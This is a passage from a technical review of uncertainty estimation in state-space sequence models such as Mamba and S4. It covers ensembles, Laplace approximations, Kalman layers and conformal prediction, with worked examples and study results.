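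*Enhancing Global Sensitivity and Uncertainty Quantification in Medical Image Reconstruction* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) describes MambaMIR, a model that reconstructs MRI, CT and PET images from incomplete measurements. Like VMamba, it scans the image along four paths to produce four sequences. MambaMIR then masks one sequence, chosen at random, by replacing it with zeros before the recurrence. Repeated passes give a set of reconstructions, and their variance at each pixel forms an uncertainty map for the clinician.

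Because the four sequences repeat the same information, removing one degrades the image less than ordinary dropout does, and there is no dropout rate to tune. Huang and colleagues show that their masking is a special case of dropout, so it may share the weakness that Djupskås and colleagues found. The map shows where the result depends on which scans remain, which may not be where the scanner or anatomy is unfamiliar. The method also needs several scans, so it can't be applied to a forecaster that reads sensor data in only one direction.

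### HealthMamba

*HealthMamba* (Yu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) combines several of these methods. Its model forecasts daily visits to four types of healthcare facility in each county, using a Mamba that also exchanges information between counties. One set of outputs, trained with the pinball loss, gives the ends of a 90% interval. Another gives a mean and variance, and Monte Carlo dropout adds an estimate of epistemic uncertainty.

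A final step widens the intervals using held-out data. It measures how far each true value lies outside its interval, counting values inside as zero, and extends both ends by the 90th percentile of these distances. This simple method is related to conformal prediction. It can't narrow intervals that are too wide, because the 90th percentile is zero once 90% of the values lie inside.

The table gives interval scores for forecasts three days ahead, where lower is better:

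| State | Plain Mamba | Best of 13 other models | HealthMamba | Did plain Mamba reach 90% coverage? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | 77.2 | 77.2 | 75.0 | Yes |
| New York | 30.6 | 30.0 | 29.4 | No |
| Texas | 61.5 | 60.2 | 58.9 | No |
| Florida | 567.4 | 436.1 | 420.9 | No |

HealthMamba reached 90% coverage in all four states and scored 2% to 3.5% better than the best other model. If the other models did not get the same widening step, that step alone could explain the difference in coverage. The main comparison reports only whether each model reached 90% coverage, so 91% and 99% would look the same.

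In the ablation, removing any one of the three uncertainty components raised the California score to between 80 and 90. Oddly, replacing the graph-based Mamba with a conventional one gave a score of 117, far worse than the 77 that plain Mamba achieved on the same data. One part of the training loss also works against the purpose of dropout by penalising any spread between the dropout predictions. This trains the network to produce similar dropout predictions on familiar data, and may make them similar on unfamiliar data too.

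Yu and colleagues also let the model abstain when its uncertainty was high. The average error was lowest when the model made predictions only for the cases it was most certain about, and rose as it made more, so the uncertainty helps to rank the errors. This could be partly because counties with more visits probably have both larger errors and wider intervals. Ranking errors also doesn't show that the uncertainty is calibrated. Abstention can fail under shift, and *Beyond Accuracy* found that its satellite-image models made confident errors that abstaining on low confidence could not avoid.

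HealthMamba's intervals contained most of the true values during the first COVID-19 lockdown in Los Angeles and a hurricane in Texas, both in 2020. This is weak evidence of robustness to shift because the model probably trained on data from the same events. The data run from January 2019 to April 2022, and 80% of them went into training. If the split was chronological, the training period lasted until about August 2021 and included both events, and even a random split would probably have put neighbouring days of each event in the training set.

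### Ensembles and Laplace approximations

A deep ensemble consists of several networks with the same design, each trained separately from a different random start. The ensemble averages their predictions and uses their disagreement to estimate epistemic uncertainty. Five networks need five times the training, storage and computation of one.

Averaging the probabilities from several networks usually lowers confidence, which can improve or worsen calibration. Suppose three networks each give 80% to one of two classes, are right 80% of the time and make independent errors. When all three agree, their average confidence is 80%, but they are right 98.5% of the time. When they split two to one, the average confidence in the majority's class is 60%, but the majority is right 80% of the time. Overall, the ensemble is underconfident by 19 points even though each network is perfectly calibrated. *Uncertainty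 Quantification and Deep Ensembles* (2020) reports that standard ensembling does not generally improve calibration, and that the order of averaging and correcting matters.

The example may also explain a result from Roschewitz and colleagues. In their ensembles of three, temperature scaling gave better calibration on familiar data when applied after averaging, but better calibration under shift when applied to each member before averaging. A temperature fitted after averaging removes the ensemble's underconfidence on familiar data, which would otherwise help offset the members' overconfidence under shift. With either order, ensembles were better calibrated under shift than single models. Adding unrelated images helped single models but often made ensembles worse.

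Ensembles can miss gaps in what the model has learned. *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (2026) warns that members which converge to similar solutions give narrow intervals even when they share an error. Young shows that in a linear model with more weights than training examples, training changes the weights only in directions that occur in the data, so each member keeps its random starting values in the other directions. Disagreement therefore rises on inputs that point in a new direction, but doubling the scale of the starting weights quadruples its variance without changing what the members have learned.

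In the simplified Mamba discussed earlier, a token in an entirely new direction would make every ensemble member erase half its state, so the amount erased would not vary between members. Full Mamba models have random starting weights and several layers, so the amount should vary more between members, but it is unknown how much more.

Evidence from larger networks is mixed. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) found that disagreement among ensemble members shrinks by 17% to 37% for each tenfold increase in parameters. The epistemic uncertainty that the ensemble misses shrinks faster, so disagreement captures a larger share of the total as models grow. If this holds for SSMs, ensembles of small forecasters would miss the most epistemic uncertainty.

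For forecasts, each ensemble member should also predict a variance, because disagreement between members doesn't capture the noise in the data. *Interpolation of GEDI Biomass Estimates with Calibrated Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) found that this greatly improved an ensemble of five networks that estimate forest biomass. Even so, the standardised errors had a standard deviation of 1.76 instead of 1. A single network of another kind was better calibrated and trained in about a tenth of the time.

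A Laplace approximation estimates epistemic uncertainty from one trained network. As *laplax* (2025) explains, it treats the weights as normally distributed around their trained values, with a precision given by the curvature of the training loss. If the loss rises steeply when a weight changes, the data determine that weight well. A weight with a precision of 100 has a standard deviation of 0.1. If changing that weight by 1 would change the prediction by 3, the prediction has a standard deviation of about 0.3. A real network has too many weights for the exact calculation, so software approximates the curvature.

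In an SSM, this approximation could represent uncertainty about the rate of forgetting. Suppose an entry in an S4 model's state keeps 99% of its value at each step, with a standard deviation of 0.5 percentage points. After 100 steps it keeps 37%, with a standard deviation of about 18 points, so a prediction that relies on old evidence would become less certain. But the approximation describes only small changes around the trained weights, and it would not detect a change in the relation between input and outcome. A Kalman layer instead keeps a variance for the state itself.

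No one appears to have published a test of a deep ensemble or a Laplace approximation on S4, S5 or Mamba. The closest work is *Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration with Finite-State Probabilistic RNNs* (2020), which included an ensemble of ten LSTMs. On film reviews, the paper's own probabilistic recurrent network had a lower ECE than the ensemble.

### Comparing the methods

Some of these methods need no extra data to run, but all of them need labelled shifted data to show whether they work.

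| Method | Data needed | Extra cost | Uncertainty captured | Evidence in SSMs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | Labelled held-out data, ideally including some from the shift | Almost none | Rescales total confidence without separating its causes | None in the studies above |
| Predicted variance | Training data only | One more output or a second network | Aleatoric | Mamba-ProbTSF: good on two synthetic datasets, too many extreme errors on electricity, no deliberate shift |
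| Monte Carlo dropout | Training data only | Many passes per prediction | Meant to be epistemic, but may not grow on unfamiliar inputs | HealthMamba as one component; MambaMIR with masked scans |
| Laplace approximation | Training data again, to estimate curvature | Curvature calculation, plus derivatives for each prediction | Epistemic, for small changes around the trained weights | None found |
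| Deep ensemble | Training data only | Training, storage and computation multiplied by the number of members | Epistemic where members disagree; also aleatoric if each predicts a variance | None found |

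## Keeping an uncertainty estimate inside the state

Corrections at the output treat a state near zero the same way whether nothing happened or, as in the pump monitor, the layer has lost its record. A Kalman layer stores a variance for each entry of the state and updates both at every input. When the state is near zero, a small variance means that the evidence supports that value, and a large variance means that there is little evidence. This helps only if the variance is about right, which researchers have rarely checked in neural layers.

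### Predict, then update

For a state with one entry, the Kalman filter keeps an estimated mean m and its variance v. Each step has two parts:

Predict: m⁻ = a m,  v⁻ = a² v + p

Update: m = m⁻ + K (y − m⁻),  v = (1 − K) v⁻,  where K = v⁻ / (v⁻ + r)

Here a is the share of the state that carries over to the next step, y is the observation and r is the variance of the measurement noise. The process noise p is the variance that random changes in the state add at each step. The Kalman gain K sets how far the estimate moves towards the observation.

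If a = 0.9, p = 0.1 and r = 1, and the state starts with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, the predicted variance is 0.91 and the gain is 0.48. A reading of 2 then moves the mean to 0.95 and cuts the variance to 0.48. With a less noisy sensor (r = 0.1), the gain would be 0.90.

The gain works much like Mamba's gate, but it also depends on how uncertain the state already is. If a, p and r are constant, the gain in this example settles at 0.215. The mean then follows m = 0.706 m + 0.215 y, which an ordinary S4 layer could compute. *Bayesian Optimality of In-Context Learning with Selective State Spaces* (2026) proves that a selective SSM can represent the Kalman mean for any linear system with known parameters and Gaussian noise. A Kalman layer therefore adds the variance and a built-in rule for changing the gain when the reliability of the inputs changes.

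An ordinary Mamba can also learn to encode some uncertainty. In *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* (2025), a linear readout of a Mamba's final layer explained 40% of the variation in entropy on a hidden Markov task. Mamba's equations don't guarantee this on other data.

### Kalman Linear Attention

Kalman Linear Attention, which Shaj and colleagues presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, is a Kalman layer meant to replace a Mamba or attention layer. Its state follows an Ornstein-Uhlenbeck process, which drifts back towards zero while random noise pushes it around. With decay rate α, noise strength σ and step size Δ, one step gives

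a = exp(−αΔ),  p = (σ² / 2α) (1 − exp(−2αΔ))

All three are learned constants, whereas Mamba computes a new Δ for each token. From each token, the network computes an observation, a factor k that links the state to that observation, and a precision s (the inverse of the noise variance). The precision of the state, λ = 1/v, then follows

λ_t = λ_{t−1} / (a² + p λ_{t−1}) + φ_t,  where φ_t = k_t² s_t

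The first term is the precision after the predict step, and φ_t is the precision the new token adds. With a = 0.9, p = 0.1, φ = 1 and a starting precision of 1, the precision rises to 2.10, then 3.06, and settles near 4.64.

The process noise makes the precision settle. With p = 0, the formula divides the precision by 0.81 and adds 1 at every step, so the precision grows without limit. The table shows what happens if the true process noise is 0.1 and a filter uses p = 0.

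| Readings | Precision, p = 0.1 | Stated standard deviation | Precision, p = 0 | Stated standard deviation | Actual standard deviation of the p = 0 filter's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.10 | 0.69 | 2.23 | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| 2 | 3.06 | 0.57 | 3.76 | 0.52 | 0.58 |
| 10 | 4.64 | 0.46 | 39 | 0.16 | 0.59 |
| 20 | 4.64 | 0.46 | 352 | 0.05 | 0.69 |

After 20 readings, the second filter's 90% intervals contain the true state only about 10% of the time. Its gain has also fallen to 0.003, so new readings barely correct its estimate. Shaj and colleagues report that fixing p at zero often made training diverge in their larger language models, because the precision grew without bound.

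### Why the layer can run in parallel

The precision update is not linear, so the pairwise merging that S5 uses does not apply directly. But it can be rewritten as a fraction:

λ_t = ((1 + pφ_t) λ_{t−1} + a²φ_t) / (p λ_{t−1} + a²)

Functions of this form are called Möbius transformations. Four numbers describe each one, and applying two in a row is the same as multiplying their 2 × 2 matrices. In the example, each step has the matrix with rows (1.1, 0.81) and (0.1, 0.81). Multiplying it by itself gives (1.291, 1.547) and (0.191, 0.737), and a starting precision of 1 then leads straight to

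(1.291 + 1.547) / (0.191 + 0.737) = 3.06

A computer can therefore merge the matrices with a parallel scan, as in S5. Once it has all the precisions, it can compute the product of mean and precision with a second, ordinary scan, because that product follows a linear update. At 2,048 tokens, the fastest version was about 350 times faster than a step-by-step Kalman update.

This works because the precision never depends on the mean. In *KOSS* (2025), another SSM with a Kalman-style gain, the gain depends on the hidden state as well as the input, so the model has to process the segments of a sequence in order and can run in parallel only within each one.

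### A surprising value does not raise the variance

The same independence limits how much the variance can show about a shift, because the filter uses the observed value y to update the mean but not the variance. Suppose the filter in the example has settled and predicts a reading of 0. The table compares an ordinary reading with an extreme one.

| Reading | New mean | New variance | 90% interval for the state |
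|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.215 | −0.74 to 0.78 |
| 10 | 2.15 | 0.215 | 1.39 to 2.92 |

A reading of 10 is almost nine standard deviations from the prediction, but the interval is only as wide as it would be for a reading close to the prediction. This is correct under the filter's assumptions, which treat the noise levels as known and an extreme reading as chance. *A Normal Variance Mixture Model for Robust Kalman Filtering* (2025) states that the filter's variance matches its errors when those assumptions hold and there are no outliers. A broken sensor or a new kind of patient violates these assumptions.

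In Kalman Linear Attention, an unusual token can still affect the variance through φ, which the network computes from the layer's input. If training included unreliable tokens, the network may have learned to give similar ones a low precision. For a new kind of token, the value of φ could be arbitrary.

Because φ can't be negative, even the best response can only set it to zero, so that the token adds no precision. In the example, this would raise the variance from 0.215 to 0.274. If every later token also had φ = 0, the variance would rise toward 0.526 but no further, because a and p are constants.

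A high φ would do more harm. With φ = 10 and k = 1, the layer would keep only 24% of its old mean, and its variance would fall to 0.073. An unfamiliar reading would erase most of the layer's memory while making the layer more certain, which is the Kalman version of the pump monitor's failure.

### How variance grows over a gap

A Kalman layer has a clearer advantage when data are missing. With no observation, the filter skips the update and only predicts, so the variance moves towards its long-run level. For a decay rate of 0.5, a noise strength of 1 and a variance of 0.2 before the gap, the Ornstein-Uhlenbeck formulas give:

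| Gap | Share of the mean left | Variance added by noise | Total variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 95% | 0.10 | 0.28 |
| 1 | 61% | 0.63 | 0.71 |
| 5 | 8% | 0.99 | 0.99 |

An ordinary SSM that uses elapsed time as its step size produces the values in the table's second column but not those in the last. Later normalisation can then restore the model's earlier confidence, as in the missing-day example. A separate variance would survive that normalisation if the output layer received it.

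As published, Kalman Linear Attention uses the same constant Δ for every token, so a user would have to replace Δ with the elapsed time to account for gaps between tokens. The standard version also passes only the mean to the next layer.

The long-run variance may also be wrong for the cases that have gaps. After a gap of 5, the layer's estimate is close to the average state it learned in training, with the usual spread around it, but the condition of patients whose monitoring has stopped may vary more than that. The total variance in this example approaches 1 but never exceeds it, so even a very long gap can't widen the estimate beyond that limit.

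### Comparing errors with the stated variance

Engineers have long had a test for whether a Kalman filter's variance is right. *Kalman Filter Tuning with Bayesian Optimization* (2019) gives two versions. The normalised estimation error squared (NEES) divides the squared error in the state by the filter's variance, which requires the true state. The normalised innovation squared (NIS) needs only the observations:

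NIS = (y − m⁻)² / (v⁻ + r)

For a single observed quantity, the NIS is the square of the standardised error used to check Mamba-ProbTSF, so its average should be 1. According to *Kalman Filter Auto-tuning through Enforcing Chi-Squared Normalized Error Distributions with Bayesian Optimization* (2023), an average above the expected range means that the filter is overconfident, and one below it means that the filter is underconfident. The reading of 10 in the earlier example has an NIS of 78, whereas 95% of values should be below 3.8. The NIS therefore shows that the reading was unexpected, which the variance does not.

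A deployed model has only one running sequence, so *Kalman Filter Meets Subjective Logic* (2020) averages the normalized innovation squared (NIS) over a time window. If the filter is right, the average over 20 readings should fall between 0.48 and 1.71 in 95% of windows.

A filter can pass this test even when its state variance is wrong. After 20 readings, the filter without process noise has an average NIS of about 1.5, which is inside that range, but its average NEES is about 170. Most of the error in predicting the next reading comes from measurement noise, which the filter models correctly, so the NIS hardly reflects the error in the state.

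Discarding outliers also distorts the test. *Selection-Induced Contraction of Innovation Statistics in Gated Kalman Filters* (2025) points out that many filters reject readings far from the prediction, so the usual interpretation does not hold for the readings that remain. If a correct filter rejects the most extreme 5%, the average NIS of the rest is 0.76 instead of 1. An engineer could mistake this for underconfidence and shrink intervals that were already right.

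Neural Kalman layers that learn only through the mean also get no signal about the overall size of their variances. If p, r and the starting variance are all 100 times larger, v⁻ is too, and the gain K = v⁻ / (v⁻ + r) does not change. The means and every prediction based on them stay the same, while the NIS falls from 1 to 0.01. The network learns which inputs to weight more than others, but its variances could all be 100 times too large or too small.

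An engineer can make the size of the variance meaningful by training with a loss that depends on it, or by rescaling it afterwards on held-out data. The final check should compare the predicted variance with errors in the real outcome, such as blood pressure. The hidden state has no true value to compare with, because its units are an arbitrary result of training.

### Kalman layers in reinforcement learning

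In *Uncertainty Representations in State-Space Layers for Deep Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability*, Luis, Bottero and colleagues (2024) gave reinforcement learning agents a Kalman layer as their memory. The network computes the measurement noise at each step, while the process noise is a learned constant. Removing the update step turns the layer into a plain SSM, so comparing the two isolates the effect of that step.

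In one of their tasks, the agent sees noisy numbers and must decide whether the true average is above or below zero. It can ask for another number, usually with a penalty, or give its answer. They deliberately shifted the noise, which had a standard deviation between 0 and 2 in training and between 2 and 3 in the test.

The Kalman agent earned the highest return among the agents with a learned memory, in the training range and beyond it. It matched an agent that received the exact Bayesian mean and standard deviation in the training range, but not under the shift. It requested more numbers when the noise was greater or the average was close to zero, while the plain SSM and Mamba adapted their requests less. In one hand-picked episode, the first two numbers were misleadingly positive. The plain SSM answered incorrectly after four numbers, while the Kalman agent requested more and answered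 correctly.

This is the best evidence so far that a Kalman layer can respond sensibly to a shift. But the shift only strengthened a kind of noise the layer had already seen. The layer could have learned in training to give extreme values less weight, and this rule would still apply at a higher noise level. The study also measured rewards and did not test whether the layer's variance matched its errors.

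In nine robot-control tasks with noisy observations, the Kalman update significantly improved on the plain SSM overall. The gating in Mamba and in the GRU, an older recurrent network, did not. The agents also played 12 memory games and puzzles. The table shows five of them, with a maximum score of 1:

| Task | Plain SSM | With Kalman update | Mamba | GRU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minesweeper, easy | −0.31 | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.92 |
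| Bandit, easy | 0.61 | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Bandit, hard | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.61 | 0.71 |
| Noisy pendulum, hard | 0.64 | 0.68 | 0.66 | 0.70 |
| Recall of the first item, medium | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.58 | 1.00 |

The Kalman update helped in all five cases, but the GRU, which had about 40% more parameters, did as well or better in each without any explicit variance. A better score is therefore weak evidence that a model represents uncertainty well.

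Luis and colleagues also tried including the variance in the layer's output and, separately, making the process noise depend on the input. The version with neither change performed best overall. In that version, the variance affects only the gain, so its overall size doesn't affect the agent's behaviour.

### KalMamba and the training objective

In *KalMamba* (Becker, Freymuth and Neumann, 2024), a Mamba takes the past observations and actions and outputs the decay, an offset and the process noise for each step. A Kalman filter then uses these to estimate the state. Because the process noise can change with the input, an unfamiliar observation could raise the variance much further than in Kalman Linear Attention, if it leads the Mamba to output a larger process noise.

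Becker and colleagues tested KalMamba on four robot-control tasks. With camera images as input, it did slightly worse than two established probabilistic models, RSSM and VRKN. With noise added to both observations and actions, it clearly beat RSSM and almost matched VRKN, which also uses Kalman updates. KalMamba was much faster on long sequences. At 256 steps, VRKN had completed only 65% of its training after 24 hours, while KalMamba finished with little extra computing time. They report rewards and running times, and the agent acts on the mean alone.

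KalMamba's training depends on the variance, because it maximises a lower bound on the probability of the observations. Becker and Neumann (2022) found in *On Uncertainty in Deep State Space Models for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* that the choice of bound matters. In their example, someone says that a box contains a hamster, and then a cat jumps out. If the earlier belief can't be revised, the only explanation left is that hamsters sometimes turn into cats. Similarly, RSSM can't use later observations to correct its estimate of an earlier state, so it models the mismatch as process noise.

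A test on a simulated linear system with a known process-noise variance of 0.01 confirmed this. RSSM's training objective significantly overestimated the noise, while an objective based on smoothing, which revises earlier estimates using later observations, recovered the correct value. KalMamba also uses smoothing during training.

This is one of the few tests of a learned variance against the truth, but the simulated data had no shift. Becker and Neumann argue that the overestimate helps RSSM handle situations it did not see in training. Correcting the process noise on familiar data could therefore remove a safety margin that was useful on unfamiliar data, as with the underconfident image classifiers described earlier.

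### Tests of Kalman Linear Attention on language

Shaj and colleagues first tested single layers on six artificial tasks. The table gives accuracy in percent on the four tasks where the models differed most. The version with sampling draws several states from the layer's distribution and averages the resulting predictions, so its training loss depends on the variance.

| Task | Mamba | Kalman Linear Attention | With sampling | Without process noise |
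|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compression | 78.4 | 85.0 | 88.9 | 72.9 |
| Selective copying | 80.6 | 90.7 | 91.5 | 75.7 |
| Fuzzy recall | 30.8 | 45.7 | 43.3 | 43.2 |
| Memorisation | 100.0 | 98.9 | 99.9 | 100.0 |

Process noise matters most for compression and selective copying, where the layer has to keep some information and discard the rest. Gated DeltaNet, a recurrent model without a variance, reached 90.3% on selective copying, so that task does not require an uncertainty estimate. Sampling improved three of the four scores and slightly lowered the fourth.

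In language models with 180 million parameters trained on 10.9 billion tokens, Kalman Linear Attention averaged 42.8% over eight benchmarks, compared with 42.3% for Mamba and 42.2% for a transformer. Without BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, Mamba leads Kalman Linear Attention by 0.2 points. A transformer with only its last layer replaced by Kalman Linear Attention scored 45.0%, and its lead over the plain transformer does not depend on BoolQ.

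These results are all accuracies. For selective copying, Shaj and colleagues also plot the layer's variance, which falls as the layer reads more tokens and jumps at the tokens it has to copy. They take the jumps as a sign that the layer treats those tokens as especially informative. But by the precision formula, a very informative token should lower the variance, so it is hard to interpret the plotted variance as a measure of confidence.

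The paper presents the plot as a view of the layer's internal behaviour, explicitly does not claim calibrated uncertainty, and leaves the detection of out-of-distribution prompts to future work. Its language models pass only the mean between layers, so a later layer receives no direct information about an earlier layer's uncertainty.

### Estimating the state of a power grid

*Selective State-Space Models for Koopman-based Data-driven Distribution System State Estimation* (Alabdulrazzaq and Hodge, 2026) applies a similar design to local electricity networks. Its model, MambaDSSE, estimates the voltage at every connection point (bus) of a simulated network from noisy measurements at 10% of them. A Mamba sets the dynamics and process noise of a Kalman filter, and a decoder turns the filter's mean and variance into voltages. The training loss is the squared error of those voltages.

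The table gives the mean absolute error and the root mean squared error for the smallest and largest networks. The mean absolute error counts each error in proportion to its size, while the root mean squared error gives more weight to large errors.

| Model | Mean absolute error, 71 buses | Root mean squared error, 71 buses | Mean absolute error, 6,746 buses | Root mean squared error, 6,746 buses |
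|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 0.0058 | 0.065 | 0.0098 | 0.109 |
| LSTM with Kalman filter | 0.0056 | 0.061 | 0.0089 | 0.099 |
| Mamba | 0.0043 | 0.061 | 0.0077 | 0.092 |
| MambaDSSE | 0.0032 | 0.059 | 0.0056 | 0.090 |

Adding the filter to Mamba cut the mean absolute error by about 27% on both networks but the root mean squared error by only 2%, because typical errors shrank while the largest hardly changed. If errors were normally distributed with constant variance, the root mean squared error would be about 1.25 times the mean absolute error, but for MambaDSSE on the smallest network it is about 19 times. A normal interval would therefore be badly wrong unless the predicted variance correctly identified the few cases with very large errors, most of which are in the voltage angles.

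The study also tested a change in sampling rate, using models trained on one-minute data. At 15-minute intervals, MambaDSSE's mean absolute error rose by 7%, from 0.00166 to 0.00178. The error of the LSTM, which also has a Kalman filter, rose by 154%, so the filter alone can't explain MambaDSSE's smaller increase.

A grid can change more in 15 minutes than in one, so the process noise for each step should normally be larger at the 15-minute rate. Alabdulrazzaq and Hodge do not compare the filter's variance with its errors at either rate. The simulation provides the true voltage at every bus, so they could do so if the decoder also produced a variance for each voltage.

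## Adjusting intervals and weights after deployment

The corrections described so far use settings chosen before deployment. Operators can use new data to check whether those settings still fit, but how much they can learn depends on whether the true outcomes become known. An electricity company learns the actual demand soon after each forecast and can check whether the interval contained it. The operator of a satellite-image classifier may never get another label, which leaves only the images and the model's predictions to work with.

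### Split conformal prediction

Conformal prediction sets the width of an interval from the model's past errors. In the split version, an engineer runs the model on labelled examples that it did not train on and records a score for each, usually the absolute error. With 99 examples and a 90% target, the engineer takes the 90th smallest error. If that error is 3.2 degrees, every new forecast gets an interval of ±3.2 degrees.

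This works if the old examples and the new one are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. The new error is then equally likely to have any of the 100 ranks, so 90% of the time it is among the 90 smallest. This holds for any model, including S4 and Mamba, even if its predictions are poor.

Drift breaks exchangeability because the new errors tend to be larger than the old ones. *SteelAgent* (2026) reports an extreme case with a conventional model that predicts the strength of steel. When the test data came from a source absent from training, the model's 90% intervals contained only 37.6% of the true values. Coverage reached 91.0% in its other tests. The method could not detect that the source was new, so the average interval width hardly differed, ranging from 357 to 412 megapascals across all tests.

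If only the inputs have changed, an engineer can apply importance weighting to the past errors, as described for temperature scaling and with the same limits. This requires estimating how much more common each kind of input has become, as *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (2026) explains.

### Adaptive conformal inference

Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, use each new outcome to correct the next interval. Their method, ACI, replaces the fixed miss rate α with a working value α_t and builds each interval from the 1 − α_t quantile of past scores. After each outcome it applies

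α_(t+1) = α_t + γ(α − err_t)

where err_t is 1 if the interval missed and 0 if it did not. With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.01, a miss moves α_t from 0.100 to 0.091, which widens the next interval. A hit moves it to 0.101, which narrows the next interval slightly. One miss therefore cancels nine hits, and α_t stays level only when the intervals miss 10% of the time.

The guarantee follows from the fact that α_t can't wander far. Once it falls below 0 the interval becomes infinite and can't miss, and once it rises above 1 the interval is empty and can't hit. Gibbs and Candès show that after T outcomes

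|average miss rate − α| ≤ (max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + γ) / (Tγ)

whatever the data do. With the values above and α₁ = 0.1, the right-hand side is 91/T. After 1,000 outcomes, coverage must lie between 80.9% and 99.1%, and after 10,000 between 89.1% and 90.9%.

This guarantee applies only to the long-run average. An algorithm that gave infinite intervals nine times in ten and an empty one the tenth time would have exactly 90% coverage. Coverage can also differ between groups, as it did between calm and stormy days in the earlier example. In a Mamba forecaster, the misses could cluster after long gaps or unfamiliar readings. The bound also doesn't guarantee coverage at any particular step. Angelopoulos, Candès and Tibshirani (2023) point out in *Conformal PID Control for Time Series Prediction* that guaranteeing coverage at each step, with no assumptions about the data, would require infinite intervals.

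ACI takes time to react to a sudden shift. If the errors are normal and their standard deviation doubles, coverage drops from 90% to 59% while the past scores all come from before the shift. With γ = 0.01, ACI needs roughly 40 outcomes on average to bring coverage back to 80%. A larger γ speeds this up but makes the interval widths fluctuate more. It also reduces the number of consecutive misses that produce an infinite interval, which is 12 at γ = 0.01 when starting from α_t = 0.1.

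Gibbs and Candès used γ = 0.005 to predict the volatility of 12 stocks with a standard financial model, and ACI kept coverage near 90% throughout. They plotted four of the stocks, chosen because the fixed method clearly failed on them, such as Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Time Series Forecasting* (2025) found the same contrast in a simulation. After the series' average shifted, split conformal intervals covered about 84% and ACI stayed near 90%.

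### Tests on S4 and Mamba

Conformal methods work with any forecaster, and a few researchers have used them with structured SSMs. In *Adaptive Regime-Switching Forecasts with Distribution-Free Uncertainty*, Lu, Findling and colleagues (2025) applied ACI and a version of it that combines several values of γ to five forecasters, including S4D, a simplified S4. At a 90% target, S4D's intervals covered 90.4% of a simulated Lorenz series, 90.0% of a series of sleep apnea readings and 86.2% of monthly US unemployment figures.

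The unemployment result is consistent with the theory. The whole series has 879 months, and even if all of them were test data, the bound at γ = 0.01 would allow coverage to miss its target by 10 percentage points. Interval width varied more than coverage did. S4D had by far the narrowest intervals on the Lorenz series, with a median width of 0.032 against 0.107 for the next best, but the widest of the five on the sleep data. A conformal wrapper gives a poor forecaster wide intervals, so a good forecaster is still needed. The comparison does not include S4D's coverage without adaptation, so ACI's contribution is unknown.

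*EnergyMamba* (2026) combines a Mamba that predicts quantiles with an online adjustment like ACI's. Yu, Xu and colleagues found that errors in electricity forecasts grow almost in proportion to demand, so they divide each error by the predicted interval width before comparing it with past errors. A 1-megawatt error in a district with a 10-megawatt interval then counts the same as a 0.1-megawatt error in a district with a 1-megawatt interval. They report about 6% better uncertainty estimates than the best of 15 other models, but this figure is for the whole system, including its graph network, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the online adjustment.

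A third system, in *A Unified Mamba–MoE Surrogate for Closed-Loop Simulation and Measurement-Window Forecasting* (2026), predicts how power inverters respond to sudden electrical changes and adapts a separate scale factor for each output. The paper presents the resulting coverage as an observation, not a finite-sample guarantee, because the system's errors come from overlapping windows.

### Anticipating the next error

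ACI responds only after a miss. Conformal PID control, developed by Angelopoulos and colleagues, has three parts modeled on those of the controllers that keep ovens and engines at a set point.

The first part adjusts the half-width q directly:

q_(t+1) = q_t + η(err_t − α)

The first part of the method adjusts the interval's half-width, q, after each observation. With q = 3.2 degrees and a step size of η = 0.5, a miss widens the interval to ±3.65 and a hit narrows it to ±3.15. A run of misses widens it steadily but never makes it infinite. The second part adds a correction that grows as misses accumulate. The third part is a separate model, the scorecaster, that predicts the size of the next error and can learn, for example, that errors are larger every evening.

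The main test used four-week forecasts of COVID-19 deaths in California from the ensemble behind the official US forecasts. In one bad ten-week stretch, the ensemble's 80% intervals contained the true count only twice, compared with seven times with PID control. The scorecaster had data on similar errors the ensemble made in other states, which had their winter waves at about the same time. A second test used a transformer to forecast electricity demand. Angelopoulos and colleagues did not test an SSM, and they expect large gains only when a second model can predict the forecaster's errors.

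*Conformal Prediction for Time-series Forecasting with Change Points* (Sun and Yu, 2025) covers series that switch between a few recurring modes, such as day and night. Its method, CPTC, keeps a separate α_t and a separate set of past errors for each mode. A second model estimates the probability of each mode at the next step. CPTC then takes the union of the intervals for the most probable modes, using just enough modes to reach a total probability of 90%. When night falls, CPTC can immediately reuse the settings it learned on earlier nights, whereas ACI has to adapt again.

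The table compares CPTC with ACI at a 90% target.

| Data | ACI: coverage, width | CPTC: coverage, width |
|---|---|---|
| Bouncing ball, noisy measurements | 89.8%, 3.85 | 90.2%, 3.71 |
| Bouncing ball, noisy motion | 89.4%, 2.27 | 90.5%, 1.76 |
| Simulated system with three modes | 89.9%, 6.40 | 95.0%, 2.45 |
| Traffic | 90.0%, 27.8 | 92.4%, 7.9 |
| Electricity | 89.8%, 45.7 | 91.2%, 139.8 |
| Dancing bees | 86.3%, 4.79 | 92.6%, 0.79 |

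Sun and Yu count any coverage below 90% as a failure, so ACI fails on five of the six datasets. On four of those five, it misses the target by no more than 0.7 percentage points, a shortfall that hardly matters in practice. The better argument for CPTC is that it gave narrower intervals on every dataset except electricity, where the widths vary so much between series that the averages mean little. Sun and Yu also plot an electricity series in which ACI covers too much at night and too little when the mode changes.

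CPTC tolerates mistakes about the mode. In simulations with errors injected into half of the true mode labels, coverage stayed above 90% and the intervals widened by only 4% to 11%. But when a mode occurs for the first time, such as a failed valve, CPTC has no earlier settings to return to. The forecaster in these tests was a switching dynamical system, a probabilistic state space model, rather than S4 or Mamba. Since the mode can be any category known in advance, such as weekday or weekend, an engineer could use CPTC with a Mamba model that doesn't predict modes.

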